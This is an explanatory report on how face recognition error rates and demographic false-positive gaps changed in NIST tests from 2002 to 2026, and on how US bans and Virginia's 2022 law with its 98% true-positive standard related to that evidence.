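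Whether 0.1% is low depends on the number of comparisons. The association gives a flight with 250 passengers as one example of a small gallery. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that everyone in the gallery belongs to the same group as the person at the gate, who is not on the flight. The chance of a false positive is then about 2.5% with a false match rate of 0.01%, and about 22% with a rate of 0.1%. Raising the threshold would lower both chances but turn away more genuine passengers. The gap can therefore be harmful even when the error rate in a single comparison is low, though it may be harmless where impostors are rare and a mistake has minor consequences.

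The association raised a fairer doubt about Somalia. It noted that one leading algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis but 0.07% for Ethiopians, their neighbours, and suggested that labelling errors or differences in the photographs might explain this. Grother and colleagues had considered mislabelling and rejected it. The result for Somali men was based on 1.7 million comparisons, and rates were also high when they compared Somalis with Ethiopians, where the matches were unlikely to come from one person filed under two names. They noted that most Somali women in the photographs wore headdresses, but rates were also high for the men, who did not. The cause remained unknown, so the association was right not to treat the Somali result as a simple effect of ethnicity.

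On police work, the Security Industry Association quoted NIST's statement that false positive differentials are "immaterial" when the software returns a fixed number of candidates. In the report's next sentence, NIST says the outcome then depends on how a human reviews those candidates, and cites evidence that people vary in skill at this task, often do it poorly, and perform differently depending on sex and race. The association instead presented human review as a safeguard. It said US police had used the technology for more than a decade without any example of its contributing to a mistaken arrest, and suggested that trained reviewers might be the reason. The lack of known cases is weak evidence when police don't track results, as the wrongful arrests in the Federation of American Scientists' later count show.

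A second trade association, IBIA, conceded that the worst algorithms had significant differences between groups but said that nobody would use them, according to Biometric Update. The Imperial and NtechLab results contradict the claim that only poor algorithms had such differences. Ranking algorithms by false negatives cannot settle whether that claim is true, and Grother and colleagues acknowledged that NIST's tests mainly gave developers a reason to reduce false negatives.

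The underlying disagreement was about how large a gap is acceptable. ITIF complained that critics called the technology inaccurate but refused to say what accuracy would satisfy them. That complaint has some merit, but the industry had no limit to offer either. Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever formally specified a tolerable differential for any biometric application. Without one, either side could cite a tenfold gap between two rates below 0.1% as support. The industry reading persisted, and a later opinion article, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The false narrative about bias in face recognition*, called the belief that these algorithms are biased against women and minorities simply wrong. The six developers with undetectable gaps are evidence that bias isn't inevitable, but they don't show that the other algorithms were free of it.

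### Prototypes and the software police had

Neither reading could establish how accurate any particular police force's system was, because NIST had tested prototypes, some older than others, rather than the systems police had installed. Grother and colleagues illustrated the small gaps in searches with an Idemia algorithm that NIST had received in June 2018, a year and a half before publication. A police force might have been using an older algorithm, or one from a company that had never taken part. NIST said in a statement that its face recognition evaluations measure "core algorithmic capability", which leaves out an agency's cameras, settings and staff.

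The Security Industry Association called the results a "snapshot in time", but it also claimed that key US government programmes were already using the most accurate technology. Its evidence was that suppliers to the FBI and to the border agency's traveller verification service were among the six developers with undetectable gaps. Sharing a supplier lends the claim some support, but a company can send its newest prototype to NIST while a customer keeps running an earlier release. To support the claim fully, the association would have needed to name the version each agency used.

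Some of the trade press handled this better. When the report was published, Biometric Update included NIST's warning against generalizing across algorithms, and ASIS International, an association for security professionals, passed on the advice to know "your use case", "your algorithm" and "your data". That advice is harder to quote than a single ratio, but any other use of the report requires guessing which software an agency has.

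ITIF's estimate for San Diego shows how much guessing that could involve. Police and other agencies there searched a database of 1.8 million mugshots 25,102 times in 2018. ITIF estimated how the best algorithms would have performed on those searches, assuming that half the people were in the database, that the photographs were as good as NIST's, and that the threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for people who were not enrolled. For one of NEC's algorithms, it estimated 13 false positives and 33 false negatives in the year. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate applies to NEC's prototype on NIST's kind of photographs. San Diego's agencies had not tracked how well their own searches worked, so nobody could compare the estimate with the actual results.

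## The NIST series from 2002 to 2026: how fast errors and gaps changed

NIST tests continuously and lets each developer submit a new algorithm every four months, so newer algorithms soon followed the prototypes in its 2019 report. Later results show that the report aged quickly, as the best software came to miss far fewer matches, but false positives stayed many times as common in some groups as in others.

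### The first measurements of gaps

NIST's tests showed differences between groups long before 2019. In 2002, the leading systems identified men more often than women, by 6 to 9 percentage points. They also did better with older people, failing to identify 26% of those aged 38 to 42 and 38% of those aged 18 to 22, a gap of 12 points and a ratio of about 1.5. Leading software now fails far less often on good portraits. In 2019, however, false negatives were still often more common among women and younger people, though many algorithms were exceptions.

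In 2011, Phillips and colleagues compared algorithms from Western countries with algorithms from East Asia. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Western algorithms were more accurate on white faces than on East Asian ones, and the East Asian algorithms showed the reverse. East Asian faces were therefore not simply harder to tell apart, because both sets of algorithms would then have done worse on them. The Federation considers training data the likely explanation. Developers can change their training data, so the study gave some reason to expect that gaps would shrink.

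### How fast the best error rates fell

Error rates fell fastest between 2014 and 2018. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports tests of database searches with 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST reported that the best algorithm failed in about 0.2% of searches for people who were in the database, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. Developers had switched in the mid-2010s to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on very large collections of photographs.

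For later years, the Federation of American Scientists compared NIST's results from 2020 and 2025. Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests, gives NIST's figures for March 2023 and October 2026 on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. The table applies the halving-time formula to the best algorithm at each date. It derives the 2020 error rates from the Federation's statement that errors fell fivefold in searches and threefold in verification.

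| Task | Period | Misses at start | Misses at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 2010 to 2014 | 5% | 4% | 12 years |
| Database search | 2014 to 2018 | 4% | 0.2% | 11 months |
| Mugshot search with a threshold | 2020 to 2025 | about 0.25% | 0.05% | 2.2 years |
| Verification, good frontal photos | 2020 to 2025 | about 0.4% | 0.13% | 3.2 years |
| Verification, visa photo against border photo | March 2023 to October 2026 | 0.16% | 0.14% | 19 years |
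| Verification, two mugshots | March 2023 to October 2026 | 0.21% | 0.20% | about 50 years |

The last two halving times are too uncertain to use as forecasts, since rounding could account for much of a change from 0.21% to 0.20%. But they show that the best verification error rates on these photographs had almost stopped falling. The Federation's threefold drop probably happened mostly before 2023, although its figures come from a somewhat different test.

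Projecting any one of these rates forward would have been badly wrong. Extending the 2010 to 2014 trend to 2018 would have given a failure rate of about 3% of searches, some 16 times the actual rate. Extending the 2014 to 2018 trend to early 2023 would have given well under 0.01%. But Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that Idemia's algorithm correctly matched 99.88% in the February 2023 test with 12 million mugshots, which leaves 0.12% unmatched.

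Search errors also fell at different speeds depending on what counted as success. In the 2018 figures, a search succeeds if the right person comes first in the list, whatever the score. In the Federation's figures, the score must also pass a threshold so strict that only about one in 300 searches for someone not in the database returns anyone. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a weak score, so only a human could tell true matches from false ones. Developers therefore had much more room to improve on the stricter measure, and their results on it did improve.

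The errors that remain are hard to remove, and NIST's 2019 explanation of them still holds. NIST attributed most of them to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor images. In June 2026 Grother listed the same three causes and added children.

Progress has continued on harder photographs. In Neurotechnology's figures for pairs of photographs whose head angles differ by at least 45 degrees, the best miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.24% between 2023 and 2026. Grother showed the same trend by using photographs of himself to search for his 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first with a strong score when his head was turned 60 degrees from the camera, and the 2026 algorithms did so when he was in full profile. One man's photographs are only an illustration, but they suggest a kind of improvement that the flat mugshot results don't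 capture.

Individual companies can also improve faster than the best available error rate. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that its newest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 version in searches that link visa and border photographs. If the two versions were a year apart, the company's errors would be halving at least every 16 months or so. But a company that moves from third place to first can halve its errors while the best available rate hardly changes.

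Products on sale at the same time differed more in accuracy than the best products improved over several years. In October 2026, the best algorithm missed 0.28% of matches between pairs of border photographs, compared with 0.32% for the best algorithm from March 2023. The median algorithm among all developers in October 2026 missed 4.70%, about 17 times as many as the best. An agency would therefore have missed far fewer matches with the best software of 2023 than with the median software of 2026.

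Some accounts of the series overstate the improvement. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the error rates of top verification algorithms on mugshot-type and visa photographs fell from close to 50% to a fraction of a percent in four years. If the final rate was 0.5%, errors halved about every seven months. The starting figure looks too high, because the best search algorithm of 2014 failed only 4% of the time, and search is harder than verification.

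Anyone citing an old error rate therefore needs to know how results on that benchmark have changed since. By 2025, the best verification error rate from 2020 was three times too high, but the best mugshot error rate from March 2023 was still nearly right in October 2026.

### What happened to the gaps

NIST had no agreed way to express an algorithm's demographic gaps in one number, which made the gaps hard to track over time. In July 2022 it published a draft on the problem, Interagency Report 8429. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST considered three measures proposed by researchers at the Maryland Test Facility, added two of its own, and found none ideal.

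NIST preferred the measure it now uses in its online tables, the highest rate divided by the geometric mean. A score of 1 means equal rates. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. Biometric Update described the results as progress on bias but said it was hard to tell how much. The 2019 report had mostly used simple ratios, so its figures aren't comparable with these.

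Corsight AI, one of the companies tested, took the 2022 results as vindication. Its chief privacy officer, Tony Porter, called the argument that face recognition cannot be fair "frozen in time". The company reported equal false match rates for men and women across the Black and white test groups. Porter had a fair complaint about people who ignore new results, but Corsight's score for false matches was 20.63, so the rate in its worst group was still more than 20 times the geometric mean.

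The best later data come from the table on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated on 5 March 2025. NIST sorts people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, then compares good portraits of different people within each group. Each algorithm has one threshold, set so that three in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match.

The Federation of American Scientists used these results to calculate averages for the ten best-performing systems. False positives were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. In 2019, false positives were usually 2 to 5 times as common for women as for men. The top ten systems' average was still within that range more than five years later, so there is no sign that this gap was closing.

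The largest ratio of false match rates that the Federation quotes is 358, which compares the worst of 50 groups with the best. The top algorithm falsely matched pairs of West African women over 65 about one time in 50, and pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about one time in 15,000. When the Federation compared all West Africans with all Eastern Europeans, the ratio for the same algorithm was 17.4, so a headline could accurately report either figure on the same day. Multiplying 17.4 by the average ratios for sex and age gives about 230, which shows how gaps of ordinary size can combine into a very large one.

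The gaps remained in 2026. In June, Grother presented results for men aged 20 to 35 from an algorithm by the company Innovatrics. False match rates ranged from about one in 24,000 for pairs of Polish men to one in 1,550 for pairs of Ghanaian men, a ratio of about 15 to which age and sex did not contribute. Demographic disparities also persisted in the September results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

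### Gaps in searches

NIST also began publishing gaps between demographic groups in database searches. Slides updated in December 2025 describe a gallery of border photographs of about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, which NIST searches using better photographs taken at application offices. The slides give examples with very different results. In one, the false positive identification rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the Eastern European rate. In a third, no group has more than three times the rate of Eastern European women.

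These ratios depend partly on the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches mostly stay within a group, the N × false match rate shortcut can roughly separate the effect of group size from that of the software. The gallery has 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so the software would account for a factor of about 60 in the 200-fold gap. It has only 0.38 times as many West African women as Eastern European women, so their 19-fold gap would correspond to a factor of about 50 from the software.

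The two gaps that looked ten times apart are thus about equal after adjusting for how many people from each group are in the gallery. The third example could even come from an algorithm with no gap between East Asian and Eastern European women in single comparisons, because the difference in group size alone would produce a ratio above 3. This rough arithmetic doesn't fit every search algorithm, but it shows why NIST warns against applying these search figures to another gallery.

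### Successive versions from the same developers

Averages across leading algorithms can hide opposite trends at different companies. The Federation of American Scientists therefore tracked individual developers through NIST's one-to-one results up to March 2025. It began with the 20 best systems, which came from 12 companies, and kept the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it calculated whether the ratios by region, sex and age tended to rise or fall over time.

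All three ratios rose at SenseTime and fell at Toshiba, Idemia and ROC, an American company formerly called Rank One Computing. The other four companies had mixed results. Some companies significantly reduced both the absolute and the relative gap within two or three years of their first evaluation, while at others the relative gap grew even as the absolute gap shrank.

The Federation used a correlation, which measures how consistently a ratio rises or falls but not by how much. A company whose ratio fell from 20 to 19 in four even steps would score as well as one whose ratio fell from 20 to 2. With only four or five versions, one unusual submission could also change the result. The analysis is good evidence that companies differed but weaker evidence of how much any of them improved.

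Other results support the favourable reading for two of the three companies. In September 2022, Idemia announced that its algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups and the fairest results of the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The same algorithm had the fourth-lowest miss rate in three of NIST's categories. The claim came from the company, but the Federation's later calculation is consistent with it.

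Like Idemia, ROC seems to have reduced its gaps while remaining accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 ROC's new version had the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs. Grother used ROC's submissions from 2017 to 2026 as his example of "broad durable gains".

SenseTime's results show that accuracy can improve without the gaps between groups shrinking. The company led two categories of NIST's search test in February 2023, yet in verification the ratios between groups' error rates had grown over successive versions of its algorithm. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the most accurate algorithms could be expected to have smaller demographic differentials. That is somewhat reasonable for false negatives, because an algorithm with very few misses overall can't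 have many in any one group. But it was a poor guide to false positives by 2025, when the top algorithm's false positive rate was 358 times as high for its worst group as for its best.

Buyers can't assume that a newer or higher-numbered version is better, either. NIST (2020) found that the number of misses could differ tenfold or more between versions from one developer. One NEC algorithm prepared its templates much faster than another but missed 20 times as many people. Some developers had submitted a fast version and an accurate version together.

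Results for older algorithms also become harder to find. NIST (2020) listed only two algorithms per developer in its verification report and removed earlier ones as new ones arrived. Neurotechnology counted 728 algorithms that NIST had tested by March 2023, but only 396 appeared in that month's results table. An agency that wants to check older software has to look in archived reports, and the current table may give it too favorable a view of its vendor.

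### Why errors fell faster than gaps

NIST's way of setting thresholds explains part of the difference. In the demographic table, NIST fixes each algorithm's overall false match rate at three in 100,000, so greater accuracy shows up as fewer missed true matches. Suppose an old algorithm misses 1% of true matches at that setting and its successor misses 0.25%. The headline error has fallen by three quarters, but the group with the highest false match rate is still falsely matched as often as before, unless the developer has evened out false matches between groups.

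The operator of a real system could instead use the improvement to raise the threshold until the new algorithm missed 1% again, which would lower the false match rate for every group. The Federation is right that absolute differences tend to shrink as software improves, but for false positives this happens only if the operator makes matching stricter, and a shop that prefers to catch more suspected shoplifters may not do so.

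Stricter matching can also make the relative gap larger. According to NIST, false positive gaps arise when one group's similarity scores are shifted relative to another's. The table uses a simple model of this effect, which assumes that scores for different-person pairs follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but that the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher. The threshold is given in standard deviations above the first group's average.

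| Threshold | False match rate, first group | False match rate, second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.023% | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.00034% | 11.9 |

The software and its shift are the same in every row. As the threshold rises, the absolute gap almost vanishes, while the ratio more than doubles. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but the model shows that the ratio depends on the threshold as well as the algorithm. An operator using a looser threshold than NIST's might therefore correctly report a smaller ratio.

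Separate thresholds for different groups would not fully solve the problem, even where an operator could apply them. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), researchers agree that face recognition is less accurate for women, who often have both more false matches and more false non-matches. A higher threshold for women would reduce their false matches but increase their false non-matches.

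Developers have also had more reason to reduce missed matches than to reduce gaps in error rates between groups. NIST's main verification results rank algorithms by how many true matches they miss at a fixed false match rate, and companies advertise their places in those rankings. In August 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) listed scalability, profile matching and real-world performance as areas where companies were now competing, but did not list equal error rates between groups.

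Publishing the gaps also seems to have created some competition over them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*, Grother said in 2021 that several developers had begun to work on the problem, as NIST had intended, but many had not. Brendan Klare, a co-founder of ROC, told the Federation that NIST's evaluations had helped his company find and reduce certain differences between racial groups. IDEMIA's 2026 announcement included a "top tier" result on false positive fairness alongside its accuracy rankings. Both companies had good results to advertise, so their statements are better evidence of what is possible than of what the industry as a whole has done.

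Training data is the most common explanation for the gaps, and it probably accounts for some of them. A network trained on few faces from a group may not learn the features that distinguish its members. The Federation gives the extreme example of a training set with a single Black person, from which the network would learn to treat dark skin as that person's identifying feature. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection taken from news stories, 77.5% of the photographs showed men.

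Balancing a dataset takes more than equal numbers of photographs. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset included equal numbers of white, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. In some experiments, balanced data did not produce equal accuracy for men and women or across races, and in others, less balanced data gave smaller gaps. Researchers also disagree about which groups to balance, for example whether Chinese and Japanese faces should count as one group or two.

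Companies rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial algorithm's gap comes from its training data. NIST says that false positives occur mainly because faces are similar, even in excellent photographs. But similarity between relatives or people from one region is unlikely to determine the size of the gap by itself, because Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced theirs while SenseTime's grew.

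### How far the figures can be trusted

Chance alone is unlikely to turn equal rates into a ratio in the hundreds, though the exact value of 358 is less certain than the existence of a large gap. NIST's false positive test uses more than a billion pairs. An even split over 50 groups would give each about 20 million pairs, so even a rate of one in 15,000 would mean more than 1,300 false matches. The split isn't even, and older West African women are likely to be among the smaller groups. Smaller groups produce noisier rates, and dividing one noisy rate by another adds more noise.

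People filed under two names can also add apparent false matches, and the Federation notes that such mistakes may be more common for some countries than for others. But they can't easily explain the highest rates. Suppose a group has 10,000 photographs, and one in ten shows a person who also appears once under another name. If NIST draws pairs at random, only about one pair in 100,000 will show the same person under two names. Mistakes on that scale could slightly raise a rate of one in 15,000 but could not produce a rate of one in 50.

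Other labels are also imperfect. For 0.2% of people in NIST's search gallery, the recorded sex differs between photographs, because of a typing error or a change in how the person reported their sex. Country of birth is only a proxy for ancestry, and cameras and lighting differ between countries. These problems make small differences between regions unreliable, especially for false negatives.

Changes to the test can look like changes in the software. NIST (2021) reported a correction for unsuitable images in its search test, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and pictures on walls behind the intended person. The correction lowered the miss rates of all algorithms, so part of the improvement between the best search results of 2018 and 2023 came from cleaner data rather than better software.

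Entry rules can have a similar effect on averages. NIST already required developers to show high accuracy in verification before entering the search test in 2019. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that it set a new minimum in October 2026. If weaker newcomers stay out, the median search result may improve without any developer writing better software. The best result in each category would not change, so it is the safer measure of progress.

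The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Paravision, another developer, argued in 2024 for judging bias by the highest false match rate of any group, as Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias* reports. An algorithm with false match rates of 0.001% and 0.03% for two groups has a ratio of 30, while one with rates of 0.05% and 0.1% has a ratio of 2, yet the first is less likely to falsely match people in either group. A company with low error rates and a high ratio has an interest in Paravision's measure, but it is also the more relevant measure for a person at risk of a false accusation.

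Klare told the Federation that in practice his company finds differences between racial groups of a factor of about 1.5, much lower than NIST's estimate. If that is right for false positives, the NIST ratios greatly exaggerate what customers experience. Klare's figure could reflect looser thresholds, American customers instead of people born on different continents, or an algorithm with unusually small gaps between groups. It could also refer to overall accuracy or missed matches, where NIST finds small gaps too. The Federation gives no data or method for the estimate, so it can't replace NIST's results, but it is a reason to measure systems in use.

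Gaps between groups may also be larger in practice. The Federation reports some evidence that they grow as the recognition task gets harder, and worse photographs certainly raise errors overall. The leading mugshot algorithm's misses rose about 18-fold when it had to match a picture from an unattended kiosk with a visa photograph. No large collection of surveillance pictures has reliable names and demographic records, so nobody can say whether the ratio in a police search from a street camera is closer to 1.5 or 23.

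### Which 2019 statements still held in 2026

By October 2026, the 2019 miss rates no longer described leading software. In 2019, missing fewer than 0.5% of mugshot pairs put an algorithm among the best, but by October 2026 the median developer's rate was 0.44%. Results for named algorithms were also out of date, except for agencies that still ran those versions. NIST's finding that six developers had search algorithms with undetectable false positive gaps doesn't establish that the same is true of what those companies sell now, although Idemia has newer favourable results.

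As in 2019, the main pattern was that false positive rates differed between groups far more than false negative rates did. False positive rates were higher for Africans and Asians than for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men. For many algorithms, they still differed between countries by a factor of about 10 to more than 100. The newer figures by region of birth cover different populations from the US mugshots, so they can't confirm or replace the roughly tenfold increase found there for Black and Asian women.

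The advice to know one's own algorithm was, if anything, more useful by 2026, because some companies had narrowed their gaps and others had not. There was still no agreement on how large a gap is acceptable. The 2024 international standard set out how testers should report differences, but Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported research by the testing company Fime and academic partners showing that no single measure can reliably assess bias. A rule that included a 2019 miss rate would have been out of date within a few years, but a rule requiring every system to report false positives by group would still have given buyers information they needed.

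## US bans, reversals and a law that names a NIST score

In 2022 Virginia wrote a NIST test score into its law on police face recognition, a year after barring most police use. The 2022 law expired in July 2026. The legal texts of the American bans mostly object to surveillance. People who read NIST's 2019 report as clearing the technology tend to conclude that the bans went further than the data justified, but that criticism applies better to some of the public arguments for the bans than to the texts. Virginia's law permitting face recognition relied on test data much more than the bans did. The only number in it limited missed matches, although the large gaps between demographic groups are in false matches.

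### What the bans objected to

The table sets the main decisions beside what NIST had published about demographic gaps.

| Date | Decision | NIST's main results on gaps at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco bars its own agencies from using face recognition | One-to-one results only; the first search results came seven months later |
| June 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop or pause sales to police; members of Congress propose a federal moratorium | The 2019 report, six months old |
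| December 2020 | New Orleans bans police use | The 2019 report, one year old |
| April 2021 | Virginia bars most police use | The 2019 report, 16 months old |
| April 2022 | Virginia permits police use under conditions | The 2019 report, 28 months old |
| July 2022 | New Orleans allows police use for violent crimes | The 2019 report, 31 months old, and a new draft on summary measures |
| July 2026 | Virginia's 2022 law expires | A one-to-one table 16 months old and search results about seven months old |

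San Francisco was the first large US city to pass a ban. The findings at the start of its ordinance state that face recognition's danger to civil rights and liberties outweighs its claimed benefits, that the technology will worsen racial injustice, and that it threatens people's ability to live without constant government monitoring. The findings cite no studies or error rates.

The three companies acted within four days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the market and told Congress that it opposed mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon banned police use of its software for a year and later extended the ban. Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until there was a national law. NIST's report was recent, but none of the companies gave an error rate as its reason.

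The federal bill would have barred federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it. That law would have had to set accuracy standards, including by gender, skin colour and age, and protect privacy, due process and free speech. Better software could help meet the accuracy standards but not the other requirements. Congress did not pass the bill.

Virginia lawmakers approved their ban unanimously, according to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*. Both sides were arguing about who should control the technology rather than how often it made mistakes. Police agencies had been able to use the software without state or local leaders knowing. The sheriffs' association objected that the bill froze all use, and said it could have accepted earlier versions that let each locality decide after hearing from the public.

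The wording of the 2021 law, which survives in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, fits that account. Police could not buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Any such statute had to give the department exclusive control of the system, keep its data confidential, forbid resale, and require a warrant for access. Nothing in the law concerns accuracy or differences between groups.

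Of these texts, only the federal bill's accuracy standards depend on how well the software works. Objections to monitoring may grow stronger as software improves, because a system that rarely misses a face is better at tracking people. American Police Beat (2022) recalls criticism of police for arresting people at racial justice protests after analysing street camera footage. More accurate software would not have resolved the objection of protesters who thought police should not be identifying them at all.

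The charge that bans went too far is more persuasive against people who supported them mainly by quoting the "10 to 100 times" figure. NIST had found no detectable false positive gaps in search algorithms from six developers, so that evidence alone could not justify banning every algorithm. A rule about which systems police may buy would have fitted it better. But later results supported San Francisco's concern about racial injustice. The city acted before NIST had any search results by group, and when those came, they showed large gaps in many algorithms, which persisted in 2026.

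Objections to surveillance can weaken for other reasons. Police might show that searches solve serious crimes, or that enforceable rules prevent tracking. NIST doesn't test either, so its error rates aren't enough to judge whether a ban was right.

### Why Virginia changed its mind

Virginia's reversal had little to do with new accuracy data. Lawmakers had seen the ban as temporary while they studied the technology, according to American Police Beat. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator who wrote the new bill, argued that moderate use would help police solve and prosecute crimes more efficiently. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reports that members of both parties supported the bill. New Orleans loosened its ban three months later, when the city was worried about violent crime.

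Virginia's lawmakers banned face recognition in 2021 and permitted it in 2022 without any change in the evidence about bias. They had the same main NIST report on demographic gaps in both years. By 2022 they gave more weight to helping investigations, and were perhaps more confident that rules could contain the risks.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) lists 14 permitted purposes, from identifying someone reasonably suspected of a crime to identifying a dead body. Police could not track an identified person's movements through public places in real time or build a database from live video. They could not use a match to establish probable cause in an application for a search or arrest warrant, though a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. An operator who searched for a purpose not on the list committed a misdemeanour, and an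 agency had to dismiss an operator who broke its policy twice.

Some critics also wanted limits on the purpose of surveillance. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, published in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, compared the bill with Colorado's, which prohibited using the technology to record people exercising their free speech and assembly rights, and Washington's, which prohibited identifying people for taking part in lawful activity. Virginia's bill had no such clause. Its ban on real-time tracking would not have stopped an officer from running a face search on a still photograph of a demonstration, although the officer would have needed one of the 14 permitted purposes.

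In 2021 California, New Hampshire and Oregon restricted face recognition in police body cameras, while Texas, Florida and the FBI kept using the technology, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Virginia Law Bans Local Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021).

### What the 98% score measured

Virginia was the first state to require that NIST evaluate the face recognition its police use, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The association wrote that many people consider such testing essential to getting the highest-quality technology, but the requirement was less demanding than that suggests.

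The accuracy clause appears in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*. An algorithm had to meet two conditions:

- It had achieved "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more NIST datasets relevant to the way police would use it.
- It had shown "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

The state's purchasing division could approve only technology that NIST had evaluated, and it had to require vendors to submit NIST results every year to confirm that they still complied.

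A true positive is a correct match between two photographs of the same person. An algorithm that finds 98% of those matches misses the other 2%, so the first condition limits false negatives but not how often the software matches two different people. Suppose one algorithm misses 1% of true matches and has a false match rate 50 times as high for Black women as for white men. Another misses 3% and has equally low false match rates for everybody. Only the first algorithm meets the 98% requirement, although the second is less likely to implicate an innocent Black woman.

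The statute also did not specify the false match rate at which an algorithm had to reach 98%. NIST fixes that rate in its main verification rankings, usually at one in a million, so Virginia in effect relied on NIST's testing conventions.

Virginia chose a measure for searches that does not limit false positives. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) lists the approved algorithms under a heading that includes "R=1, T=0". NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) defines R as the number of candidates examined and T as the threshold. A search counts as successful if the right person comes first, whatever the score. With no threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database returns a wrong person.

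That choice is defensible because NIST recommends the same kind of score for police investigations after a crime, in which a person reviews the most similar faces. A strict threshold could exclude the culprit when the photograph is poor. But the reviewer alone must then reject innocent people, and the state's 98% figure doesn't measure how well reviewers do that.

The second condition could have filled the gap, but nobody set a numeric threshold for it. The law also didn't specify whether "performance" meant missed matches, false matches or both. Most good algorithms would pass on missed matches, where differences between groups are usually small, but hardly any of the leaders would pass on false matches, given the 23-fold average difference between West Africans and Eastern Europeans among the ten best systems of 2025. The condition also covered skin tone, which NIST's tables by age, sex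 and region of birth do not report.

The directive repeats the phrase "minimal performance variations" but sets numerical standards only for accuracy. Its list includes two approved versions each from Corsight and Innovatrics. Both companies have had algorithms with large false positive gaps in NIST's results, though Virginia may have approved different versions. Still, a buyer could not assume from the list that a company's false positives were evenly spread.

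Some officials received a stricter account of the law than its text supports. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, states that approved software had to reach 98% true positives "across all demographic groups". The enacted clause requires 98% on at least one dataset and deals with demographic groups separately. The summary may preserve wording from an earlier version of the bill. Even an algorithm that found 98% of true matches in every group could still have had much higher false match rates in some of them.

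### How many algorithms pass

By 2026, good software easily scored 98%. Biometric Update reported in March that an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th among more than 350 for matching pairs of border photographs. It missed 1.08% of true matches, so at least 112 algorithms scored above 98% on that dataset. On pairs of mugshots, which are easier, the median developer's best algorithm missed 0.44% by October 2026. At least half of the developers could therefore meet the 98% condition on a dataset relevant to police work.

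The 2% miss rate that Virginia adopted as its limit in 2022 would have excluded every search algorithm in 2014, when the best one missed twice that share of people. By 2022 the limit excluded mainly weak products, because leading software had reached about a tenth of that miss rate four years earlier. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for one of NEC's search algorithms.

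Virginia's purchasing officials set a somewhat stricter test than the statute. According to their directive, every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five one-to-one datasets or at least three search datasets. That makes it less likely that a vendor qualifies through one unusually favourable set of photographs. But an algorithm could still qualify for police searches on one-to-one results alone, and those don't reliably predict how some search software performs.

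The state's approved list had only 15 algorithms in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. An algorithm's absence from the list does not mean it failed, because the directive excludes developers barred from state contracts and agencies can request a review of unlisted algorithms. The list therefore can't show how many products would have met the standard.

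The yearly check was sensible but could have done more. An unchanged algorithm gets the same score on an unchanged dataset every year. The check therefore catches a vendor that has replaced its software with a worse version, but not an approved version that has fallen far behind newer ones. The 2025 list included both idemia-010 and idemia-011, and the directive did not require agencies to choose the newer one. A limit tied to current results, such as missing no more than three times as many matches as the best algorithm, would have tightened as the technology improved. It might also have forced agencies to spend money replacing software that worked well enough.

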